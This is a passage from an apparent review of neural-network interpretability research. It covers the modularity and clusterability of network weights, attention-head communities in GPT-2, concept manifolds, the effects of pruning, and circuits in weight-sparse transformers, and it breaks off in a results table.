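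Computing the eigenvalues was slow, partly because of a coding problem, so the test used small MLPs and digits reduced to 7 by 7 pixels. With ten networks per row, the averages were:

| Penalty? | Pruned? | N-cut | N-cut of shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| yes | no | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
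| no | yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| yes | yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Without pruning, the penalty did not reduce accuracy, but it lowered the n-cut of the shuffled copies even more than that of the networks. It had mainly changed the sizes of the weights, not their arrangement. With pruning, it did produce relative clusterability, but the error rate rose from 6.6 to 10.4 per cent, though Filan and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small.

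The other method, clustered initialisation, changes the weights only once, before training. Each hidden unit gets one of ten tags at random. Weights between units with the same tag are multiplied by 4.6 and all others by 0.6, which keeps the average size the same. In MLPs this worked much better than the penalty. After pruning, the n-cut for digits was 5.75, against 9.20 for shuffled copies and 8.88 for ordinary pruned networks. Accuracy hardly changed (98.3 per cent, against 98.4). The method worked less well in CNNs. The small networks passed the shuffle test before pruning but not after, and the VGG networks failed it both before and after.

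The tags were random, so the strongest clusters in these digit networks probably reflect a division that someone imposed before the network had seen a single digit. Digits evidently do not require any particular grouping of units. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, came to rely on arbitrary groups too. They divide the units on each side of a weight matrix into *k* groups, pair the groups up, and measure

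C = (sum of squared weights inside the paired groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

For the four-unit example, C is 32/34, or 0.94. This is higher than the 80 per cent of connection strength that stays inside the groups because squaring gives large weights more influence. In an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, spectral clustering into two groups reached a C of only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random groups.

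Golechha and colleagues then made C part of the training objective, so that a higher C lowered the loss. At first they chose the groups by clustering, but the advantage disappeared during training, so they switched to equal-sized blocks of consecutive units. A one-layer transformer trained this way solved modular addition with essentially no weight between groups. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, they measured how far C could rise in each layer's MLP matrices before performance suffered. In every layer but the first, the limit was higher for the matrix leading into the MLP's hidden units than for the one leading out. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) instead draws on ideas about the brain. In networks that learn by trial and error, it gives units positions in space and penalises long connections.

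### Transformers

The 2020 and 2021 experiments covered only networks that are fairly small by current standards, nearly all of them image classifiers. They are awkward to extend to language models because, as Filan notes, it is not obvious how to turn an attention layer into a weighted graph or represent a computation that involves many tokens at once.

The MLP blocks inside a transformer are easier to analyse, since they are ordinary layers. Golechha and colleagues found about as little separation in Pythia-70m, a small language model, as in their image network. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) applies the n-cut method to each MLP block of a vision transformer, using 12 groups and 20 shuffled copies for comparison, and reports that pruning makes the weights more modular but not the computation. Pruning also raised the share of groups containing under 1 per cent of a block's units from 20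 per cent to about 40 per cent, although together these groups never held more than 1.5 per cent of the units.

For attention, Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, uses whole attention heads as the points of the graph. Each head reads from certain directions in the transformer's main channel and writes to others. The strength of a connection depends on how well the directions one head writes to match those a later head reads from:

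C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ · ‖W‖)

W is the matrix the first head writes with, R is the matrix the second head reads with, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C, which is unrelated to the C above, ranges from 0 to 1. If the two heads had random orientations, C² would average 1 divided by the width of the channel. Rotating the channel's axes does not change C, so this graph avoids the problem that made networks A and B look different.

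Training changes these connections. In GPT-2 small, 47 per cent of the possible connections between heads were at least two standard deviations stronger than chance, and 42 per cent were at least that much weaker. In a version with random weights, each figure was about 2 per cent. Wang kept the 1,051 connections, out of 28,512, that were exceptionally strong for their type and for the distance between layers. The Louvain algorithm then sorted 133 of the 144 heads into five communities, each spanning at least eight of the 12 layers.

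The evidence that these communities are distinct is mixed. Louvain looks for groups with high modularity, which is the share of connections inside the groups minus the share expected by chance. The five communities had a modularity of 0.283, but standard approximations suggest that a random graph with as many heads and links would score roughly 0.27, because an algorithm that searches for groups will find some in any graph. More convincingly, ten runs with different random starts produced largely the same groupings, with an average similarity of 0.84 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means chance. Disabling one community also removed 95 per cent of GPT-2's ability to copy repeated text, while disabling similar random sets of heads removed about 2 per cent. In another model, GPT-Neo, however, disabling random sets did almost as much damage as disabling the community.

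Wang also compared individual units in the MLP blocks, checking whether the direction one unit writes to matches the direction a later unit reads from. In GPT-2 small, about 141,000 pairs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.2 in absolute value, compared with 14 expected by chance. These are only one in 4,400 of all pairs, and most of the others are no better aligned than random directions.

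## Do the clusters do things a person would recognise?

In GPT-2 small, disabling one group of attention heads removed nearly all of the model's ability to copy repeated text, so at least one cluster seems to do a job that people can name. Strong connections don't guarantee this. Imagine a small network that decides what someone should take on a walk. It has two inputs, rain and wind, and two outputs, umbrella and coat. Each of its four internal units carries one input to one output:

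| | Umbrella | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | unit 1 | unit 2 |
| Wind | unit 3 | unit 4 |

If all the weights are equally strong, the connections form a ring, and there are four equally good ways to cut it in two, each with a normalised cut of 0.5. Two cuts keep units 1 and 2 together, which suggests a rain group and a wind group. The other two keep units 1 and 3 together, which suggests an umbrella group and a coat group. The weight strengths give no reason to prefer either grouping.

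### Removing clusters

To find out whether a group has a function, researchers have to run the network. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) started from the ideal case of a perfectly modular network, where every sub-task is necessary, only one group of units performs it, and that group does nothing else. Removing a group would then do serious damage, because no other group could take over. They call this property importance. The units in a group would also respond to related features of the input, which they call coherence. They use both properties as signs of local specialisation, meaning that particular groups of units perform sub-tasks people can understand.

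The researchers clustered the units in image classifiers by their weights and, separately, by how closely their activations rose and fell together. They then split each cluster by layer and compared every piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. To measure a group's importance, they set all the weights into and out of it to zero and recorded the fall in accuracy. They also recorded how unevenly the damage fell on different classes, since removing a group that handled only dogs should mostly reduce accuracy on dogs. Finally, they generated an image to activate each group as strongly as possible, since one image should be able to activate a whole group if its units respond to related features.

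Hod and colleagues summarised the results in two ways. The effect measure is the average of 2*x*/(*x* + *μ*), where *x* is a cluster's result and *μ* is the average for its random groups. A value of 1 means no difference, and 1.05 means the clusters scored about 10 per cent higher. The Fisher statistic uses ranks instead:

Fisher statistic = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *pᵢ*

Here *n* is the number of clusters and *pᵢ* is cluster *i*'s position among its random groups, from 0.025 if it ranks above all 19 to 0.975 if it ranks below all of them. By chance, the statistic would average 0.98. It would be 1.86 if half the clusters ranked above all their random groups and the other half ranked below all of theirs, even though the clusters would on average rank no higher than random groups.

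These are the results for clusters found from the weights of the whole network:

| Network | Fisher statistic, damage | Effect measure, damage | Effect measure, unevenness across classes | Effect measure, response to best image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| small CNN, digits | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
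| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.96 | – |

Every network had more highly important clusters than chance would produce, even though the clustering method used no data. But the typical cluster was often unremarkable. In the CIFAR-10 networks, removing a typical cluster did roughly half as much damage as removing a random group, so these networks must have had a few vital clusters and many that hardly mattered. Filan, whose thesis includes this work, also concludes that some clusters are important and coherent and others are not.

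The class labels were the only human categories in these tests, and the average cluster matched them less well than a random group did. Lower importance doesn't fully explain this, since the clusters in the MLPs and VGG-16 mattered more than random groups did. But the result is only weak evidence that the clusters lack recognisable functions, because a group that detects edges or fur should help with many classes. A few clusters in the CIFAR-10 networks did affect some classes much more than others.

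The image test gave small differences for weight clusters. For activation clusters in the CIFAR-10 networks, the effect measure reached 1.33 to 1.38, meaning the best image excited them about twice as much as random groups. This larger effect is partly expected, because the method had chosen units that tend to be active together.

The clusters were easiest to interpret in a task with obvious parts. Hod and colleagues trained MLPs to add the two digits in the halves data. In the first layer, nearly all the clusters responded mainly to one side of the image, while random groups were much less selective. A person would recognise "left half" and "right half", but the researchers had built that division into the data. For networks without such a built-in division, they recommend using their tests to find groups worth studying, though a group's importance and coherence don't show what its sub-task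 is.

### What units receive and what they affect

The ambiguity in the umbrella network also appears in trained networks. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared two kinds of similarity between units. Units are similar upstream if they respond alike to changes in the input, and downstream if changes in their activations have similar effects on the output. In the umbrella network, upstream similarity groups the units by row and downstream similarity by column, as long as rain and wind vary independently.

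For each kind of similarity, Lange and colleagues searched for the grouping with the highest modularity, the score that Louvain maximises, with similarities in place of connections:

Q = Σ (*e_c* − *a_c*²)

The sum runs over the groups. *e_c* is the share of all similarity that lies between units within group *c*, and *a_c* is the share that belongs to the group's units when each pair's similarity is split equally between its two members. Subtracting *a_c*² removes the amount expected by chance. Suppose units 1 and 2 have an upstream similarity of 1, as do units 3 and 4, and all other pairs have zero. Grouping by rows then gives Q = 2 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.5, while grouping by columns gives −0.5. With downstream similarity, the two scores swap.

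Lange and colleagues trained 270 small networks on handwritten digits, discarded 21 that performed badly, and clustered the units in each hidden layer using four upstream and four downstream measures of similarity. Measures of the same kind usually agreed about which units belonged together, but upstream and downstream measures agreed very little. This gap was only slightly smaller in the trained networks than in 500 untrained ones. Much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present before training, while agreement among the upstream measures emerged during training.

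A network therefore need not have one true set of modules. Asking which units carry information about rain should give a different answer from asking which units affect the umbrella decision, and both answers can be correct. Wentworth's page of six clumps could also be grouped in two natural ways, by row or by column. However, handwritten digits may be a poor test. Lange and colleagues note that it isn't obvious whether the task has a meaningful modular solution, and a task with clearer parts might bring the two groupings of units closer together.

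Lange and colleagues also found a likely reason for dropout's puzzling effect on clustering. Dropout raised Q more than L1 or L2 penalties did, but hardly changed the number of groups. They concluded that dropout makes units within a group behave like copies of one another, so that when one is switched off, another can supply the same information. Such units cluster well, but they are hardly a module in the ordinary sense.

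Hod and colleagues had considered this problem and doubted that copies explained all their results. When they trained CIFAR-10 networks without dropout or an L2 penalty, the effect measure for damage rose from 0.68 to 1.03, although the Fisher statistic fell from 1.50 to 1.27. So copying can't fully explain the results, but the average cluster in these networks was barely more important than a random group.

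Dividing a network's wiring into modules may not separate its functions. Lange and colleagues cite experiments in which networks with extremely few connections between modules still mixed their functions. They also point out that separate functions often need to share information. In a cluttered scene, for example, identifying an object and locating it each help with the other.

### Recurring patterns of activity

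Another approach is to look for states that a network enters repeatedly. People make sense of speech and images by picking out recurring pieces, which psychologists call chunks. In *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) propose that a network's activity has similar pieces because it mirrors regularities in the training data. They call this the reflection hypothesis.

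Wu and colleagues began with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep an internal state. One network had 12 internal units and learned to predict the next letter in sequences where ABCD appeared among stretches of E. They sorted each unit's activations into a few levels and wrote the network's state as a string of 12 digits. A, B, C and D each had its own string, while E had many. A table of these strings identified the current letter perfectly on new sequences. Replacing the state with one recorded at a different letter changed the next prediction as expected, so the network was using these states.

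In another test, two copies of a network that had learned the words ABCD, GHI and JKLMN had to learn ABCDLMN. At each D, Wu and colleagues put one copy into the state it would normally have at the K of JKLMN, which made it predict L. That copy predicted the new sequence more accurately than the other. Changing the input letter instead of the internal state did not help. Trained networks also had more distinct states than untrained ones, apparently because they had to distinguish the CD in ABCD from the CD in CDAB.

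For Llama 3 8B, a language model, Wu and colleagues started with a word such as "cheese". They averaged the activations at each occurrence and kept the units that always stayed close to their average. A new state counts as "cheese" if

‖*h* − *h̄*‖² / *d* ≤ Δ

where *h* holds the current activations of the selected units, *h̄* holds their averages, *d* is the total number of units in the layer, and Δ is the largest deviation found in the training text. This rule recognised "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" in every layer with few false alarms, and did better than individual features from a sparse autoencoder. But the test was easy. The training and test passages were both short essays in praise of cheesecake, with several phrases in common. The comparison also set whole groups of units against single features.

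The same method also worked on a more abstract pattern, a story in which someone visits a place that sells food, buys something, eats it and reacts. Wu and colleagues used 20 stories that followed this pattern and 13 control stories that broke it. The resulting chunks became active at the ends of sentences in new stories that followed the pattern, but not in new controls. In other tests, putting the "cheese" units into their average state steered Llama's writing towards cheese, and setting them to zero could stop it from using the word. Wu and colleagues describe no comparison with random groups of the same size, so general disruption might partly explain why the word disappeared.

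In all these tests on Llama, a person had chosen the concept in advance. A method that needs no labels found 2,000 recurring patterns in each layer as the model processed Jane Austen's *Emma*. Some matched parts of speech closely, and one seemed to respond only to possessives. Picking the best of 2,000 patterns for each part of speech will produce some correlation by chance, but probably not a match that exclusive.

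The reflection hypothesis is weaker than Wentworth's. ABCD is an arbitrary string the researchers made up, and the networks represented it because it was in their data, not because it was a natural abstraction. One unit can also belong to the chunks for many words, so chunks don't divide the network into parts.

### Training for separate modules

Researchers can also make a network modular during training and then check what its modules do. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) suggested in *Seeing is Believing* that ordinary networks lack the modularity of brains partly because their units have no locations. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes neither the loss nor the usual weight penalties. Their method, an earlier version of the spatial penalty, penalises long connections and sometimes swaps units to shorten them further. Modules then become visible in a drawing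 of the network.

Golechha and colleagues, whose training objective favours weight inside fixed blocks of units, tested function more directly. They divided a CIFAR-10 network into four blocks and measured accuracy on each class with only one block switched on, then with only that block switched off. A block is sufficient for a class if the network still recognises the class using that block alone, and necessary if accuracy collapses without it. One block was both necessary and sufficient for deer, and another for trucks. This is much closer to Hod and colleagues' ideal than anything Hod's team found in ordinary networks.

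The block that was sufficient for ships also helped with aeroplanes and birds. Golechha and colleagues suggest this is because all three have a pointed front, but all three also tend to appear against sky or water. Nobody had tested either explanation, and because the blocks were arbitrary, these classes may have ended up together by chance.

The modular network also needed fewer connections for each class. Golechha and colleagues pruned away everything that didn't contribute to recognising a class and called the rest its circuit. The ordinary network's circuits were 61 per cent larger on average, ranging from 33 to 90 per cent larger across the ten classes. When GPT-2 small was fine-tuned with four blocks, one or two were usually enough for a correct prediction, while many predictions needed three or four without the modular objective.

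Smaller circuits take less work to study, but circuit size is only a proxy for understanding. A person might still be unable to say how the deer block recognises a deer. With no weights between blocks, a layer also has room for exponentially fewer nearly perpendicular directions, which limits superposition but also limits what the network can represent. Golechha and colleagues reported no loss of overall performance in the models and tasks they studied, and left harder tasks and larger models for later work.

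### Concepts without edges

Some concepts may not form clusters at all. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a 2026 post from the interpretability company Goodfire, collects examples of concepts that networks arrange along curves or surfaces. Days and months form loops in language models, years lie along a curve, and image models place colours on smooth surfaces. In a network that predicts images of a car in a valley, the car's position also lies along a curve. Moving the network's state along this curve moved the car smoothly over the landscape, while moving it in a straight line between two points garbled the images or made the car jump. Dividing the curve into clusters would add boundaries that don't match anything in the valley.

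Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the probabilities the model gave to each possible answer. Those probabilities had a shape of their own, because when the answer was Friday, most of the remaining probability went to nearby days. (People who get the day of the week wrong usually pick a neighbouring day too.)

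Distances along the two curves were closely correlated. The match was worse when Wurgaft and colleagues measured straight-line distances between the activations:

| Concept | Correlation along the curve | Correlation in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The near-perfect correlations for letters and ages are partly a result of the method. Distance along each curve is the sum of the steps between neighbours, taken in the same order for both curves, so the distances along any two evenly spaced curves would correlate strongly.

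The interventions are better evidence. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved the model's state along the activation curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they moved it in a straight line instead, probability jumped between days that were not neighbours. In some tasks, unrelated words became more likely than any proper answer near the middle of the line. When the researchers worked in reverse, searching for changes in activation that would produce a natural sequence of answers, the path they found followed the activation curve.

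Weekdays are still seven separate things, so a clustering method could sort the model's states into seven groups and correctly identify the day each time. But the groups alone would not show that Sunday comes before Monday. A car's position varies continuously, so even the groups would be arbitrary. This is a problem for clustering methods more than for Wentworth's hypothesis. Wentworth claims that the set of natural abstractions is discrete, but a single abstraction, such as the angle of a gear, can vary continuously.

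Methods that look for separate directions have a related problem. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes how sparse autoencoders break curves into pieces. For temperature, one feature responded to cold weather and another to extreme heat, and each covered only part of the curve. Sometimes the pieces don't show what the whole curve represents. Llama has a curve for words that roughly rhyme with "door", and Goodfire lists 23 autoencoder features that together reconstruct it. Their automatically generated labels include words beginning with "Hor", human evolutionary history and the names of parties in legal opinions. None of the labels mentions rhyme, although people would recognise it at once if they saw the whole curve.

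A different kind of clustering can capture a whole continuous concept instead of cutting it into categories. Goodfire grouped together autoencoder features that were active on the same inputs, then examined the space that each group covered. Several groups in Llama 3.1 8B revealed a complete curve or surface. But the published examples are a selection, and the post does not compare them with random groups of features, so they don't show how often the method finds something recognisable.

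## Does removing connections make a network easier to understand?

Engineers prune trained networks to save memory and computing time, and can often set most of the weights to zero with little loss of accuracy. If the remaining weights are the only ones that matter, a pruned network might also be easier to understand. The three-lamp network gives a reason to doubt this, because the parts left after deleting its two smallest weights depended on the choice of axes. Pruning also makes some networks more clusterable, but even a well-separated cluster may not do anything a person would recognise.

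### Pruning after training

Pruning could make a network easier to understand by removing clutter, or harder by forcing several concepts to share the remaining connections. It could also make no difference until the network starts to fail. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019) tested these possibilities on ResNet-50, an image classifier. In each round, Frankle and Bau removed the smallest 20 per cent of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained the network again. After eight rounds, the network had 16.8 per cent of its original weights and was as accurate as before.

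They counted recognisable units with network dissection. This method marks the parts of each image where a unit is most active and compares them with areas that people have labelled as particular colours, textures, objects or scenes. A unit counts as recognising a concept if the overlap covers more than 5 per cent of the two areas combined. This standard is lenient, because two areas of equal size need to overlap by only about a tenth.

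Of the 2,048 units in the last group of layers, about the same number passed throughout those eight rounds of pruning. The number then fell gradually as accuracy began to slip, but the drop stayed small until over 90 per cent of the weights had been removed. Three networks with different random starts gave the same result.

Many individual units changed even though the total stayed steady. With 89 per cent of the weights removed, nearly 80 per cent of the units that had been recognisable still were, and about 70 per cent of those still matched the same concept. This means only about 56 per cent of the originally recognisable units kept their concept. Retraining from an early stage probably explains much of the change, because it gave the network a chance to learn something new.

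Later studies used other measures, with mixed results. In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, Von Rad and Seuffert (2024) pruned GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the network in which Olah and colleagues traced circuits. They scored interpretability by how alike the images that excite a unit look, and this score had a correlation of only 0.092 with the amount of pruning. But networks pruned without retraining also scored well, including some with an accuracy of 0.1 per cent, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. The score evidently has little to do with how a network reaches correct answers.

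Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, found signs that pruning made a network harder to understand well before accuracy fell. They pruned ResNet-18, a smaller classifier, on ten kinds of image. Removing 10 to 20 per cent of the weights sharpened the maps of which pixels mattered. From 30 per cent onwards, groups of image patches that had shown only parachutes began to include water and unrelated textures. Accuracy was still 84 per cent with 70 per cent of the weights removed. The evidence from the patches is thin because it comes from inspecting one class by eye.

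Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, compared sparse autoencoder features in language models before and after pruning. After removing the smallest 30 per cent of the weights in Gemma 3 1B, they found close matches in the pruned model for 76 per cent of the rarest fifth of features and 15 per cent of the most common fifth. They suggest that pruning destroys generic features and keeps specialised ones.

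Rarely active features may match between the intact and pruned models simply because both autoencoders seem to have had the same random start. These features get little training, so both versions could have stayed near their shared starting point. When two autoencoders were trained on the same model from different random starts, they had fewer than 4 per cent of their features in common. Borobia and colleagues also found that ablating the 100 best-matched features changed the model's output no more than ablating the 100 worst-matched.

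### Do pruned networks make simpler decisions?

*Sparse but Not Simpler* examines how units work together, which none of these measures do, by extracting a circuit for each of 100 image classes in a vision transformer. A class circuit is a small set of the network's 74,160 nodes, such as units and attention channels, that preserves the network's own decisions about one class while every other node stays at its average activation. Pruned networks usually need further training to recover, and that training also changes the network, so the study includes an unpruned network with the same extra training.

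| | Intact | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| average circuit size, share of all nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| share of the remaining weights that feed the circuit | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| nodes common to nearly all circuits, relative to circuit size | 0.177 | 0.184 | 0.197 |

By each measure, the pruned networks were slightly more complicated. In a separate comparison at 70 per cent pruning, extra training alone made circuits larger by 0.24 percentage points, and pruning added another 0.58. The pruned circuits contained about three and nine times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. Even 15 per cent of the nodes is about 11,000, too many for anyone to read.

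The circuits do seem to contain the weights each class depends on. After 70 per cent of the network's weights were pruned without retraining, restoring those in a class's own circuit undid 93 per cent of the damage to that class. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42 per cent. For ordinary pruning of image classifiers, the best recent evidence still supports Frankle and Bau's 2019 conclusion that removing surplus weights doesn't make what is left easier to understand.

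Pruning for a single image is more promising. *SPADE* (Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues, 2023) starts with one image and several altered copies of it, then removes connections that make little difference to each layer's output on those images. In a test, volunteers correctly identified the part of the image that had influenced the network 69.8 per cent of the time with this method, compared with 56.7 per cent without it. But every image needs its own pruned network, so the method explains one decision at a time and doesn't divide the whole network into parts.

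### Training with few connections from the start

*Sparse but Not Simpler* suggests that pruning fails to make a network easier to understand because it removes weights only after the network has learned to compute with many of them. A network limited to few connections during training might end up organised differently. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models this way to predict Python code.

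After each ordinary update, their training procedure keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. The number of weights kept falls gradually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero at the end. A typical model has eight layers and a main channel 2,048 numbers wide, but each unit reads from only a few of those numbers.

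This limit also makes the axes meaningful. Rotating the axes of the lamp network added only one non-zero weight, but in a very sparse network it would spread each weight over many others and exceed the limit. The limit therefore favors giving a concept its own unit or channel, since spreading the concept over ten of them would take about ten times as many connections.

To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tests in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. They then pruned the model separately for each:

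1. Give every node a switch. A node is a single unit, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the main channel.
2. When a switch is off, hold that node at its average activation over the training text.
3. Adjust the switches to reduce a combination of the loss on the task and the number of nodes still on. A switch has no slope for training to follow, so the procedure uses a smooth curve in its place when working out which way to adjust it.
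4. Keep the smallest set of nodes that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer.

The non-zero weights between the remaining nodes are the circuit's edges. At the same task loss, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as those of an ordinary model equally good at predicting code. Holding only the circuit's nodes at their averages badly damaged performance, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

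However, counting edges favours a sparse model. Two groups of 50 nodes in an ordinary network have 2,500 edges between them, while the same number of nodes in a sparse network might have a few dozen. Jacob Drori repeated the experiment in early 2026 with models trained on simple stories, and counted nodes instead. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of his three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. So the advantage isn't just a result of counting edges, though it varies with the task.

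### How one network closes a string

In Python, a piece of text in quotation marks must end with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. Gao and colleagues explain how one of their models gets this right using a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges. The circuit uses an attention head, which compares the current token's query with each earlier token's key. The head then copies the earlier tokens' values, giving most weight to the tokens whose keys best match the query.

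1. In the first layer, one unit is positive for both kinds of opening mark, so it detects that a string has begun. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first unit's signal as its key and the second unit's as its value.
3. At the end of the string, the query is positive and nearly constant, so the head attends mostly to the opening mark.
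4. The head copies the value from there. A positive value makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

Suppose the string so far has ten tokens, and query times key is 4 at the opening mark and 0 at the other nine. The head then gives the opening mark e⁴/(e⁴ + 9), or 86 per cent, of its attention. If the value at the opening mark is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the value at every other token is 0, the output is 0.86 for a double mark and −0.86 for a single one.

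This account is slightly incomplete. Replacing the query with a constant raised the loss on ordinary code by about 18 per cent of the increase caused by removing the query altogether, so the small variations in the query help the model predict code. The circuit's four main components also have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses nine of them. Some nodes kept the same meaning throughout the training text, but others did not.

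A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. If two of eight tokens open a bracket, the average is 0.25, compared with 0.125 for one. But in a nested list of 20 tokens, two opening brackets give an average of only 0.1, lower than in the short flat list. Gao and colleagues could therefore test the prediction that the model would mistake some long nested lists for flat ones.

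The network should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did, even without pruning. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment also made it close a flat list twice. These results are strong because they concern the whole network's behaviour on new inputs. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, which suggests but doesn't establish that they use a similar method.

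Any programmer would recognise the concept of nesting depth, but would compute it by adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. The network instead takes an average, which happens to work on short lists. People can understand this method even though they wouldn't use it themselves, as with the network that used waves for modular addition.

Gao and colleagues worked through only three circuits by hand. They chose ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. For the bracket circuit, they also removed some redundant parts and rescaled others to compensate. The parts they left out have 1,217 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts they kept have another 283. Finding this circuit without already knowing the task would probably be very hard.

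### What sparse training costs

Making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions, since training has more places to put each connection. But the wider model takes more bits to describe. Specifying the positions of a million non-zero weights takes about 8 bits per weight if there are 100 million possible positions, and about 11 bits if there are a billion. In this case the more understandable network has the longer description, so the benefit comes from using few connections rather than fewer bits.

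The main drawback of sparse models is the computation they need, which Gao and colleagues estimate at 100 to 1,000 times that of ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Modern chips are fast because they multiply large solid blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights prevent this. The researchers have not gone beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping circuits readable, and they don't expect the method to produce a leading model. Training on more text improved predictions but also tended to make circuits larger, which is a bad sign for larger models.

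One way around this drawback is to train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with simple maps that translate activations between them at each layer. Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both tests suggest that the ordinary model holds the same information, though it may process it differently.

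Another option is to rewrite the weights after training. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace a weight matrix with the product of two sparse ones, which creates a new set of units in between. For example, a 100 by 100 matrix in which every weight is 1 has 10,000 connections, but a single new unit that reads from every input and writes to every output can replace them with 200. In language models of up to 27 billion weights, their circuits usually needed fewer connections than circuits from rival methods that changed the model's loss by the same amount. Splitting the matrices exactly into two dense ones did not have this advantage, so the sparsity matters. But Yan and colleagues mostly counted connections rather than testing whether people could explain what the connections do.

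Attention can also be made sparse after ordinary training. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) cut the connections between tokens to about 0.4 per cent of the original number in models of up to 7 billion weights, without raising the loss.

Having few weights may not be the only reason these models are readable. Gao's models also set three-quarters of the activations to zero at each node location, which helped up to a point. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited only the activations. Their model of children's stories has 8,192 units in each MLP layer, of which only eight can be active for any token. A language model used its descriptions of 100 units to pick out new examples and was right 87 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50 per cent. It scored 61 per cent for an ordinary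 model with the same loss and 67 per cent for one with the same number of units. Circuits for single predictions were also small, with a median of 12 units across 15 prompts. A network with all its connections can therefore have readable units if few units are active at once.

### Testing weights one at a time

A circuit explains what some weights do for one task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim instead asked when a single weight matters anywhere in the training text. Their method has three stages:

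1. Ablate. Set the weight to zero and measure the KL divergence between the old and new predictions at every token. Collect the places that account for 90 per cent of the total.
2. Describe. Show those places to a language model, with eight tokens of context on each side. The model writes 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, each of which says whether the weight should matter at a given token.
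3. Test. Delete the weight everywhere except where a rule applies, and measure how much of the lost performance returns. Then do the reverse, keeping the weight only where the rule doesn't apply.

The results of the third stage are the rule's recovery and inverse:

recovery = 1 − (CE_rule − CE₀) / ΔCE

inverse = 1 − (CE_not-rule − CE₀) / ΔCE

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

CE₀ is the cross-entropy loss of the intact model, and ΔCE is the rise in loss when the weight is removed everywhere. CE_rule is the loss when the weight is present only where the rule applies, and CE_not-rule is the loss when it is present only where the rule doesn't apply. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to at most half of all tokens.

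For example, suppose deleting a weight raises the loss from 3.0000 to 3.0010. If keeping the weight only on tokens where the rule applies gives a loss of 3.0001, recovery is 0.9. If keeping it only on the other tokens gives 3.0008, the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8, so the rule passes. A rule that picked half of all tokens at random would have a recovery and an inverse of about 0.5, and would fail.

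Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested Pythia-70m, one of Gao's sparse models, and two models that Drori had trained on the same stories, one sparse and one ordinary. They scored each rule on the text it was based on, then on a new piece of text, and then on ten more. To pass the last and strictest test, a weight's average score had to be at least 0.75 and reliably better than chance.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new texts |
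|---|---|---|---|
| sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
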